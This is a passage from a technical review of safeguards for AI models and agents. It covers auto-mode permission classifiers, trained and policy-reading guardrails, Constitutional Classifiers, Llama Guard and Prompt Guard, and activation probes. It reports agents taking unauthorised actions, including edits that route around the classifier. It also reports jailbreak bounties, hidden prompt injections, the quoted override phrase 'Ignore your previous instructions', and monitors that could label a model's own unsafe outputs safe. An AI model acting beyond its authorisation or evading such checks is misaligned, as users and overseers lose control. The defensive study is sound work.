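- weakening security, for instance by disabling logs
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
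- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

The last part lists exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. The classifier checks the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user asked for. It should treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion.

Fixed rules still provide some of the protection. Anthropic notes in its documentation that one developer can add an exception that overrides an organisation's ordinary block rule. For actions that must never run, it recommends a fixed deny rule, which applies before the action reaches the classifier and which nothing can override.

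Each judgment takes up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it says yes, the second stage gives the same model the same input and asks it to reason carefully. Anthropic measured the results on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
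|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot reduce misses. Here it cut false alarms about twentyfold, while the share of overeager actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. At these rates, if one real tool call in 1,000 were overeager, about one block in six would be correct.

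The 17% miss rate is quite uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for a model to detect, the true miss rate is higher.

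In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

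### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with users' own decisions when they are asked for approval, and users approve 97% of requests. In a study published in August 2026, a research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

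This is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, though the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch than an action that is wrong only because the user didn't authorise it. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but noted that 11% of the commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. He described a malicious package with instructions for the agent to run an innocent-looking setup command, and doubted that any version of auto mode could catch it.

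Anthropic's other comparisons also favour auto mode, but they are harder to interpret. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

The company Trajectory Labs tested recent Claude models in auto mode against hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. But the average success rate against the latest models was only 0.09% even without an approval check, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to block.

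### Why one stress test found that auto mode missed 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. They wrote 128 prompts that asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel stale computing jobs, restart faulty services or remove old stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Each environment contained both targets the user had authorised and similar ones the user had not. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to act on.

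The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and another language model judged each one against these lists. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (81.0%). Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

About a third of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. These files were in the project folder, so the edits ran without a check. Separating the two groups gives

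81.0% = (51/142) × 100% + (91/142) × 70.3%

The first term covers the 51 unauthorised edits that nothing checked, and the second covers the 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier judged. A better policy could not have prevented the first group. The gap seems to have lasted, because version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used for its experiments, still let permitted file operations inside the working folder skip the classifier.

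The remaining 70.3% is still four times Anthropic's 17%, and the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, though Anthropic measured it on the 52 selected actions. They do not think the two results conflict, because their test deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. A command to cancel one job looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague, and the classifier isn't given the tool output that would show the owner. It missed a larger share of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target than when it covered many, which suggests that its decisions depend more on how broad a command is than on whether the user authorised it. However, the mix of tasks explains part of that trend.

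Anthropic says auto mode is designed to block cases like one in which an agent was asked to "cancel my job" and picked the closest match by name. But in Ji and colleagues' job-cancellation tasks, auto mode missed 17 of 32 unauthorised actions.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted commands that were clearly dangerous | 1,053 | 11% |
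| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, unauthorised actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all unauthorised actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The misses increase as the danger depends less on the action itself and more on whether the user agreed to it. None of these rates is the rate for ordinary use, because measuring that would require a representative sample of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues also tested only one agent model, with one run per prompt, on the April 2026 version of the system.

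Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It made several of these changes after Apollo Research shared successful attacks. On the attacks that Apollo held back, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that some of the earlier misses happened because the classifier lacked information rather than because the policy was badly written.

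Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much auto mode would allow that a task does not need. They used 97 tasks from an existing benchmark, such as reading a landlord's notice and updating a rent payment. For each one they generated unnecessary actions, like sending money to a stranger, and gave each a weight w from 1 (reversible and affecting only the user) to 27 (irreversible and affecting other people or money). The score is

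leakage = (sum of w over unnecessary actions allowed) / (sum of w over all unnecessary actions)

Auto mode scored 0.30, while four other defences scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Allowing any use of the tools each task needed scored 0.36. Auto mode probably scored higher than the other defences because its policy mainly describes what to block, whereas several of the others work out what each task permits. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the legitimate actions, compared with 5% to 40% for the others on the same actions.

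Unnecessary actions are not always dangerous, and Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on those the agent agreed to attempt. They put an instruction in the agent's system prompt to make it propose an action. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, apparently because it treated the message as consent, as Anthropic's policy requires for most actions.

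### Policies that the model was not trained on

A model can give the right verdicts without following the policy. If a policy forbids roughly what most people consider harmful, a model that applies one fixed standard of harm will usually give the same verdicts. To test whether the policy affects the verdicts, researchers keep the content the same and change the rules.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models under different policies, using about 60 pairs of images. In each pair, an editing program had removed the harmful detail from one image and left the rest nearly unchanged. People labelled the images under five policies. None of the images violated the most permissive policy, while 59% violated the strictest, which forbade even a kiss. Models fine-tuned under a single policy did well on that policy and much worse on the others. Some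 also lost part of their general ability to follow instructions, which a classifier needs to apply a written policy.

*SingGuard* and *PolicyShiftGuard* support this finding. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes the problem to training on rules that never change. A model trained this way can learn a shortcut that links certain content directly to a verdict, and a new policy in the prompt may then have little effect. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers on 2,000 cases under 28 policy variants and found that existing ones performed poorly when the policy changed.

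All three projects address this by training the model on the same or similar content under different policies, so that it has to read the policy to get the answer right. Piao and colleagues first taught a model to describe harmful images accurately, then rewarded it for verdicts that matched the policy in its prompt. Their model scored 72.2 on a separate public test, against 43.6 for an existing image guardrail and 41.7 for a general model without this training.

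*DynaGuard* (2025) describes a model trained to apply user-written policies to text. The paper tests the model on rules it had never seen, taken from IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. It reports that this was the only model tested that could handle them.

The format of the input can matter as much as the policy. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on unfamiliar policies and on unfamiliar records of agents' actions. A model specialised in policies did well on one policy test but failed on the agent records, and a model specialised in agent records was weaker on policies. The team then trained a small existing classifier on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. Its F1 rose by 60.5 points on one test of unfamiliar policies and by 18.3 on another. Such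 large gains from so few cases suggest that the original classifier struggled partly with the format of the input, and not only with unfamiliar policies.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy. They grouped verdicts by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Every public classifier they tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. Such a classifier might assign 95% confidence to verdicts that are right 65% of the time, which undermines any system that sends only uncertain cases to a person.

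Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small text models, so the problem may be less serious for large reasoning models. OpenAI says reasoning helps gpt-oss-safeguard generalise to new policies, but its published scores do not really test this. For the tests, OpenAI used its own internal policies on the 2022 moderation set and adapted some of them for ToxicChat, and it does not say whether the models had trained on those policies. A developer with an unusual policy therefore still needs labelled cases to check the model's verdicts, especially cases where the policy departs from common sense. A few hundred may be enough, far fewer than the tens of thousands OpenAI mentions for training a dedicated classifier.

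## The case for classifiers trained on examples

Developers can train a classifier on the labelled cases they collect to check a written policy, and use the classifier instead of the policy. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make its scores match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to write down the boundary between dangerous and harmless behaviour.

### How labels become a boundary

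For each text, the classifier outputs a probability p that the text is harmful. The label y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. A loss function measures how badly p fits y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose a reviewer labelled an agent's action destructive, so y = 1 and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the action being destructive. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01, so it is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. Training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss over a batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats this many times. The trained classifier then counts a text as part of the hazard class if it scores above the threshold.

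The loss is an average, so rare kinds of harm have little effect on it unless developers give them extra weight. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained a range of small classifiers on public prompts in seven harm categories. Self-harm was the rarest, with roughly 1,300 examples in a collection of about 97,000 prompts. When the team removed the extra weighting from one small network, its F1 on self-harm fell from 57% to 20%, and its detection rate for all harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26%.

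### Words and context

The simplest text classifiers treat a text as a bag of words, which means that they ignore word order. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe a well-known example called fastText. It looks up a learned vector for each word, averages the vectors, and applies a linear classifier to the average. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that any such classifier with N classes is equivalent to one that stores only N numbers per word. With two classes, only the difference between a word's two numbers matters, so the whole classifier reduces to

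p = σ((w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the text's n words and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a probability. This is a blocklist in which every word has a learned weight, positive or negative.

Such a classifier gives "delete the cache, keep the photos" and "delete the photos, keep the cache" the same score. fastText can also give weights to short phrases, but two-word phrases barely help here because the only ones that differ are "cache keep" and "photos keep". Three-word phrases would separate these two sentences, but not longer ones in which the verb and its object are further apart.

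For many tasks, words and short phrases are enough to classify a text. On one large set of product reviews, fastText told positive reviews from negative ones with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a deep neural network. One pass through the training data took ten seconds for fastText and seven hours for the deepest version of that network. Joulin and colleagues, who built fastText, doubted whether sentiment was the right task for judging deep networks, perhaps because a word like "terrible" is usually enough to show that a review is negative.

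A fine-tuned language model can use context. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and continue training it on the labelled examples. The model represents each word according to the words around it, so "photos" can affect the verdict differently after "delete" than after "keep".

Cruz Filho and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same training labels. Their word-counting model is not fastText, but it too can only weigh words, short phrases and fragments of words. They measured false alarms on 600 harmless prompts, many of which they chose because they look like violations:

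| Classifier | False-positive rate | F1, averaged over seven harm categories | Typical time per prompt on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 25.2% | 52.9% | 1 ms |
| MiniLM, 22 million parameters | 20.7% | 49.9% | 8 ms |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 10.3% | 50.0% | 24 ms |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | 3.8% | 50.3% | 128 ms (compressed version) |

The word-counting model sorted harmful prompts into categories about as well as the others, with differences in F1 within the margin of error. Its weakness was flagging harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Some of the gap with the other models may arise because the team weighted the word-counting model more strongly towards rare harms, which tends to raise false alarms. The smallest language model was not clearly better than word counts, so fine-tuning a language model does not guarantee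 good use of context.

### Constitutional Classifiers

There may be few real examples to label for a harm such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a method for generating examples and using them to train two classifiers, one to classify what a user sends to a Claude model and another to classify what the model writes back.

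The method starts from a constitution, here a written list of restricted and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted ones include household chemicals and school chemistry. They also include topics like the purification of natural gas, apparently so that the classifier can't rely on words such as "purification". Phishing scams and computer viruses are permitted too because, although they are harmful, this classifier is not meant to catch them.

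A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any answers that are refusals.

The next step, augmentation, makes the examples more varied. Language models paraphrase them, translate them into other languages, and wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The meaning stays the same, so each new version keeps the label of the original. A team that made 20 versions of each of 500 questions would have 10,000 labelled examples without labelling any by hand.

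To limit over-blocking, the researchers added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors to the harmless examples they had generated from the permitted categories. When they left out the generated harmless examples, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed limit, so a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a higher threshold and misses more attacks.

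The last step is to fine-tune the two classifiers. The one that reads the model's answers has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes the threshold. Its loss is

L = λ · L_text + Σ L_CE(y, p_t), summed over every token position t

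Here L_CE is the cross-entropy from above, p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The researchers keep L_text, weighted by λ, to regularise training.

In use, the highest score so far decides whether the answer stops, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. The researchers therefore wanted p_t to be this running maximum. But training on the maximum alone was unstable, since each example then changes the parameters only through its highest-scoring token. They solved this by blending the two:

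p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

where s_t is the score at token t. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

The researchers ran about 10,000 jailbreak attempts to check that answers were cut off early enough. In 117 cases (1.17%), a user would have seen harmful information before the answer stopped.

The researchers also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code or cipher, whatever the message contains. Like ShellPlan with general-purpose interpreters, the system refuses what it cannot analyse and accepts some false alarms as a result.

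### Two systems, two sets of results

The best-known results of this work come from two systems. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack the first, a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions to work with and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the attacks took 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is the source of the usual figure of "over 3,000 hours".

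None of the 113 reports participants submitted got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant got more than six answers, even across all their reports combined. One report at first looked like a complete success, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

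In a blog post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, Simon Willison (2025) objected to the standard of success because he thought a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic uses the standard because a non-expert building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which assumes that a person with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the guarded model, even the most successful attacker would get a full answer 60% of the time and, the other 40%, a partial answer that gives a 50% chance of completing the step. The chance of completing each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million.

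That argument depends heavily on the number of steps. For someone who needs help with only five steps, the same assumptions give 77% without the classifiers and 27% with them. Willison's objection is therefore strongest when attackers already have most of the expertise.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a second system, which covered only chemical weapons. It used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers, and had more training data and a longer list of permitted topics. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the true increase is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points. It increased computation by 23.7%, largely because the classifiers have to process all the text the main model processes. A successor, Constitutional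 Classifiers++, reduces this extra computation by adding a probe.

In automated tests on kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had kept out of the augmentation, the second system blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked this system. The paper therefore shows that classifiers can withstand determined attackers and that they can use little extra computation and rarely disrupt ordinary use, but it doesn't show one system doing both.

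The classifiers also block chemists more often than the average refusal rate suggests. Of 1,000 harmless chemistry prompts from real users, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult, graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of easier exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the problem may be that small models aren't good enough at advanced chemistry.

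### Why examples can beat a written definition

People can often recognise a distinction they can't put into words. Reviewers might agree that one agent's cleanup was careless and another's was reasonable, yet fail to agree on a rule that separates the two. Their labels still help define the boundary, and thousands of labels can define it in far more detail than a policy of a few hundred words.

Anthropic's researchers compared their trained classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a policy-reading classifier. They tried Sonnet with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of these versions, refused fewer real conversations, and needed less computation.

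The trained classifiers had a more detailed definition of chemical-weapons harm to work from, because the written instructions described it in general terms and left out the long lists of categories that had shaped the training data. Language models have also improved a great deal since early 2025. The result is therefore good evidence that training can teach a small model a detailed boundary, but weaker evidence that a capable model given a full policy would do worse than a trained classifier today.

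Synthetic data also removes much of the delay in updating a classifier. When Anthropic found a weakness during development, it could revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain, without collecting examples by hand. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics the classifier tended to block, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

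These two advantages don't fully combine. Human labels can reflect judgments that nobody has written down. A language model produces synthetic labels by interpreting a written list, so they can add the model's general knowledge but not a human reviewer's unstated judgment.

Labelled examples also can't make up for an unclear category. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested classifiers ranging from a 4-million-parameter network to an 8-billion-parameter guard model, and all of them did badly on "harmful advice". They attribute this to the category, which overlaps with both ordinary advice and instructions for crime. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the small classifiers were all trained on labels that the 8-billion-parameter model produced and could have copied its weakness.

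### Learning the wrong difference

A classifier can lower its training loss by learning any rule that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, even if the rule has nothing to do with harm. Suppose every destructive action in a training set uses `rm` and no harmless action does. A classifier can then fit the labels perfectly by detecting either `rm` or the loss of files the user wanted, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't favour the second rule. The developer can rule out the first by adding harmless uses of `rm` and destructive actions that don't use it, but only after thinking of that shortcut.

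Anthropic's researchers had to remove accidental refusals from the generated answers because the refusals would have made the training data worse. For the second system, they also dropped examples from an automated attack generator because its supposedly harmless prompts were so close to the restricted categories that they blurred the boundary.

More strangely, the classifier that reads answers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar jailbreaks more often made the model's answers worse, and that the classifier was more likely to flag them as a result. If so, some of its success came from detecting odd text, and an attack that produced fluent answers would be harder to catch.

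The starting model can also introduce unwanted distinctions. The classifiers worked best when the researchers built them from a model trained only to predict text. Models with safety training did worse, probably because that training had already taught them a different definition of harm. Such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution restricted only discussions related to chemical weapons.

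When another model labels the training examples, its mistakes become part of the classifier's definition of dangerous behaviour. Cruz Filho and colleagues labelled their training prompts with Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier from Meta. It often failed to flag personal information, and it marked as safe some prompts from collections that contained only harmful requests. The team could correct these errors because they could spot them from the prompts' sources. Errors would be much harder to notice in collections that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

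### Llama Guard and Prompt Guard

Developers who don't want to train a classifier can download one. Older moderation classifiers mostly covered a single kind of harm. Detoxify, from 2020, scores how toxic a text is, so it doesn't cover polite requests for help with fraud. Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, was a fine-tuned language model that covered a list of hazards. In August 2026, Meta's developer documentation still listed Llama Guard 4 and Llama Prompt Guard 2 as the current versions.

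Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a classifier with 12 billion parameters that reads text and images. It can check users' prompts, a model's answers, or both. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists which of 14 categories apply. These include violent crime, privacy, hate, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons and the abuse of tools that run code.

Llama Guard falls between a trained classifier and a policy-reading one. The original version read its list of categories from the prompt, so a developer could change the list, but Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on one set of definitions. A developer who adopts it also adopts those definitions, and some are very broad. One category covers answers that contain specialised medical, legal or financial advice, which many products exist to provide. Other categories depend on facts outside the text. For example, a statement is defamatory under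 the policy only if it is verifiably false. Meta recommends more complex systems for applications where defamation, intellectual property or election information matters a great deal.

Prompt Guard 2 has a much narrower purpose. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it labels a prompt malicious if the prompt contains an explicit attempt to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or the attempt is likely to work. By this definition, "Ignore your previous instructions" is malicious even if a harmless joke follows, but a plain request for help with a crime is not. A developer who wants to catch both also needs another classifier, such as Llama Guard.

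Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in two versions. The larger has 86 million parameters and handles several languages. The smaller has 22 million, needs about a quarter of the computation, and suits English text. Both read at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. An instruction split across two pieces might then look harmless in each.

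Meta trained both versions on public collections of attacks and harmless text, on attacks it generated itself, and on attacks that people had tried against earlier versions. It added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that discourages extreme outputs on harmless prompts, to reduce overfitting to the harmless training examples. Meta also narrowed the hazard class. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, even without an explicit attempt to override anything. Meta dropped that label because the category was "too broad to be useful".

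## The case for probes that read the model's internal activations

Llama Guard and the Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models, so they have to process text that the main model also processes. A probe avoids this repeated work by using activations that the main model has already computed. With activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, whereas a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a similar reduction in computation, about a millionfold, from a study of probes that detect high-stakes conversations.

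### How to build a probe

A developer starts with labelled prompts, as for any trained classifier, runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token has its own vector, so a 200-token prompt produces 200 vectors. The developer combines (or "pools") these into a single vector or score, then fits a small classifier to the result without changing the model.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, name two methods as the most common ways to find a direction for a concept among the activations. One is to fit a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression:

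p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the pooled activation vector, w contains one learned weight for each number in x, and w · x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Training chooses w and b to minimise the same cross-entropy loss that text classifiers use.

The other method takes the direction from the average harmless case to the average harmful one:

v = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / length

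The vector v is the difference between the two means divided by its length, so v always has length 1. A new case with activations x gets the score v · x.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first high for requests about deleting files and the second high for requests that would destroy something valuable. If the harmful training requests average (3, 2) and the harmless ones average (0, −2), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean scores 3.4 and the harmless mean scores −1.6, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.9. A harmful request at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the probe flags it. But the probe also flags a harmless request at (2, 0), perhaps to clear a temporary folder, because its topic alone gives it a score of 1.2.

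This happens because few of the harmless training examples were about deleting files. If the developer had used harmless requests on the same topic, with a mean of (3, −1), v would be (0, 1) and the threshold would be 0.5. The harmful request would then score 1 and the harmless one 0. Logistic regression also needs harmless examples on the same topic.

Developers also have to choose how to pool. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common options:

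- Last-token pooling uses only the activations at the final token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.
- Mean pooling scores every token and averages the scores.
- Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. It gives each token a weight, and the probe classifies the weighted average.

The best tokens and layer for a probe to read depend on the task. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports tests of probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Averaging activations over tokens did substantially worse than using the last token's activations, and activations from about three quarters of the way through the model worked best.

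### What activations might add to the text

The main argument for probes is that a model has to represent what a request means before it can answer it. A small text classifier may be unable to decipher a request written in a cipher, but a model that gives a useful answer must have decoded the request somewhere in its activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes defended against ciphers better than language models did. *Activation Monitoring*, an early paper on the approach, reported that even simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and generalisation.

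A probe also doesn't depend on what the model says. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because the model found them difficult. They kept only the questions where five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, then tried to predict which answers were right. Probes did substantially better than asking the model whether its answer was correct. The activations apparently contained information about accuracy that the model's yes-or-no reply did not convey well.

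An ordinary probe adds no question to the model's input, which could matter more if the model were trying to deceive its overseers. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model used to monitor itself might learn to label its own unsafe outputs as safe, and that the monitoring question could trigger this behaviour. They found no evidence that this was already happening.

It is less clear that a probe needs the activations from the moment the model acted. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by changing the activations while leaving the information in the text almost the same. In their main task, a user hinted at an answer before a model judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

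One group of monitors read the model's activations from the original run. The others read activations from the same model as it processed an altered copy of the conversation. The researchers paraphrased the text in one copy, put the whole conversation inside a single user message in another, and added a system prompt to a third saying that the conversation was a replay. They trained a separate monitor for each version to predict what happened in the original run.

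Across four models, monitors using the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for those trained on single-message copies and 0.87 to 0.91 for those trained on paraphrases. On this task and a second one on prompt injection, the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered copy. The advantage was often larger on cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had an effect, which are also the hardest to predict.

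These results weaken the idea that probes succeed by detecting a unique trace of the model's decision, since the same model can mostly reconstruct the relevant information by rereading the conversation. Probing the original activations still saves computation, because the model has already produced them, while a replay requires another pass through the model. Oldfield and colleagues also used monitors much larger than a linear probe, which adjusted the model's own weights after the conversation ended. A small probe might gain more or less from the original activations than these monitors did.

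A probe has practical limits that a text classifier doesn't. Using one requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of a commercial model don't have. A probe is also specific to one model, so a developer normally has to retrain it for a new model, though some researchers have tried to transfer probes between models.

### Do different harms share a mechanism?

A probe could cover a whole hazard class more easily if models processed different harms in similar ways internally. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for this similarity in models' weights, the fixed parameters that produce the activations. They removed the weights that contributed most to a model's harmful answers, then checked what else the model could no longer do.

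They first collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model and measured the loss L = −log p(answer | prompt). For each weight W, they then calculated

I = W × ∂L/∂W

This estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. If I is −0.2, removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.2, making the harmful answer less likely. The researchers zeroed the weights with the most negative average scores, except any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

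Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers in all three main models. The reduction persisted when the researchers disabled the model's refusal and wrote the start of its answer, though the model then often produced incoherent text. General abilities stayed mostly intact, but the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

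Weights that the researchers identified using only malware requests also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities appeared mainly in models with safety training. Across checkpoints from one model's training, the separation became independent of refusal only after developers had trained the model to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones.

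The study offers encouraging but indirect evidence for detection. It suggests that these models represent harm partly as a category of its own, not just as a collection of topics. Models without the harmful-generation weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Recognition therefore seems separate from the ability to comply, so a model may still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak gets it to give a harmful answer.

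However, Orgad and colleagues did not build a detector. They showed that different harms share weights for generating harmful answers, and that the weights for detecting harm are largely separate. The study therefore does not show whether recognition is equally shared across harms, or whether a linear probe could read it from the activations. They also claim only that the removed weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are the whole mechanism.

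Shah and colleagues trained 55 probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each type of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. By their measure, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' weight vectors at nearly every layer. This fits the idea of a general representation of harm, but each probe had only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from a general instruction set, so the shared direction might partly represent the difference between the two collections. Mean accuracy fell from 90% on held-out prompts from the same sources to 65% on other collections, which also suggests that the probes had learned something narrower than harm.

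### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed public account of preparing probes for a widely used product. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because a request to find a flaw in code may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix it.

The team trained its probes on middle-layer activations from about 3,200 prompts. Almost all the prompts were short, and only 41 were attacks that developed over several turns. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and the standard probes failed badly on such long prompts.

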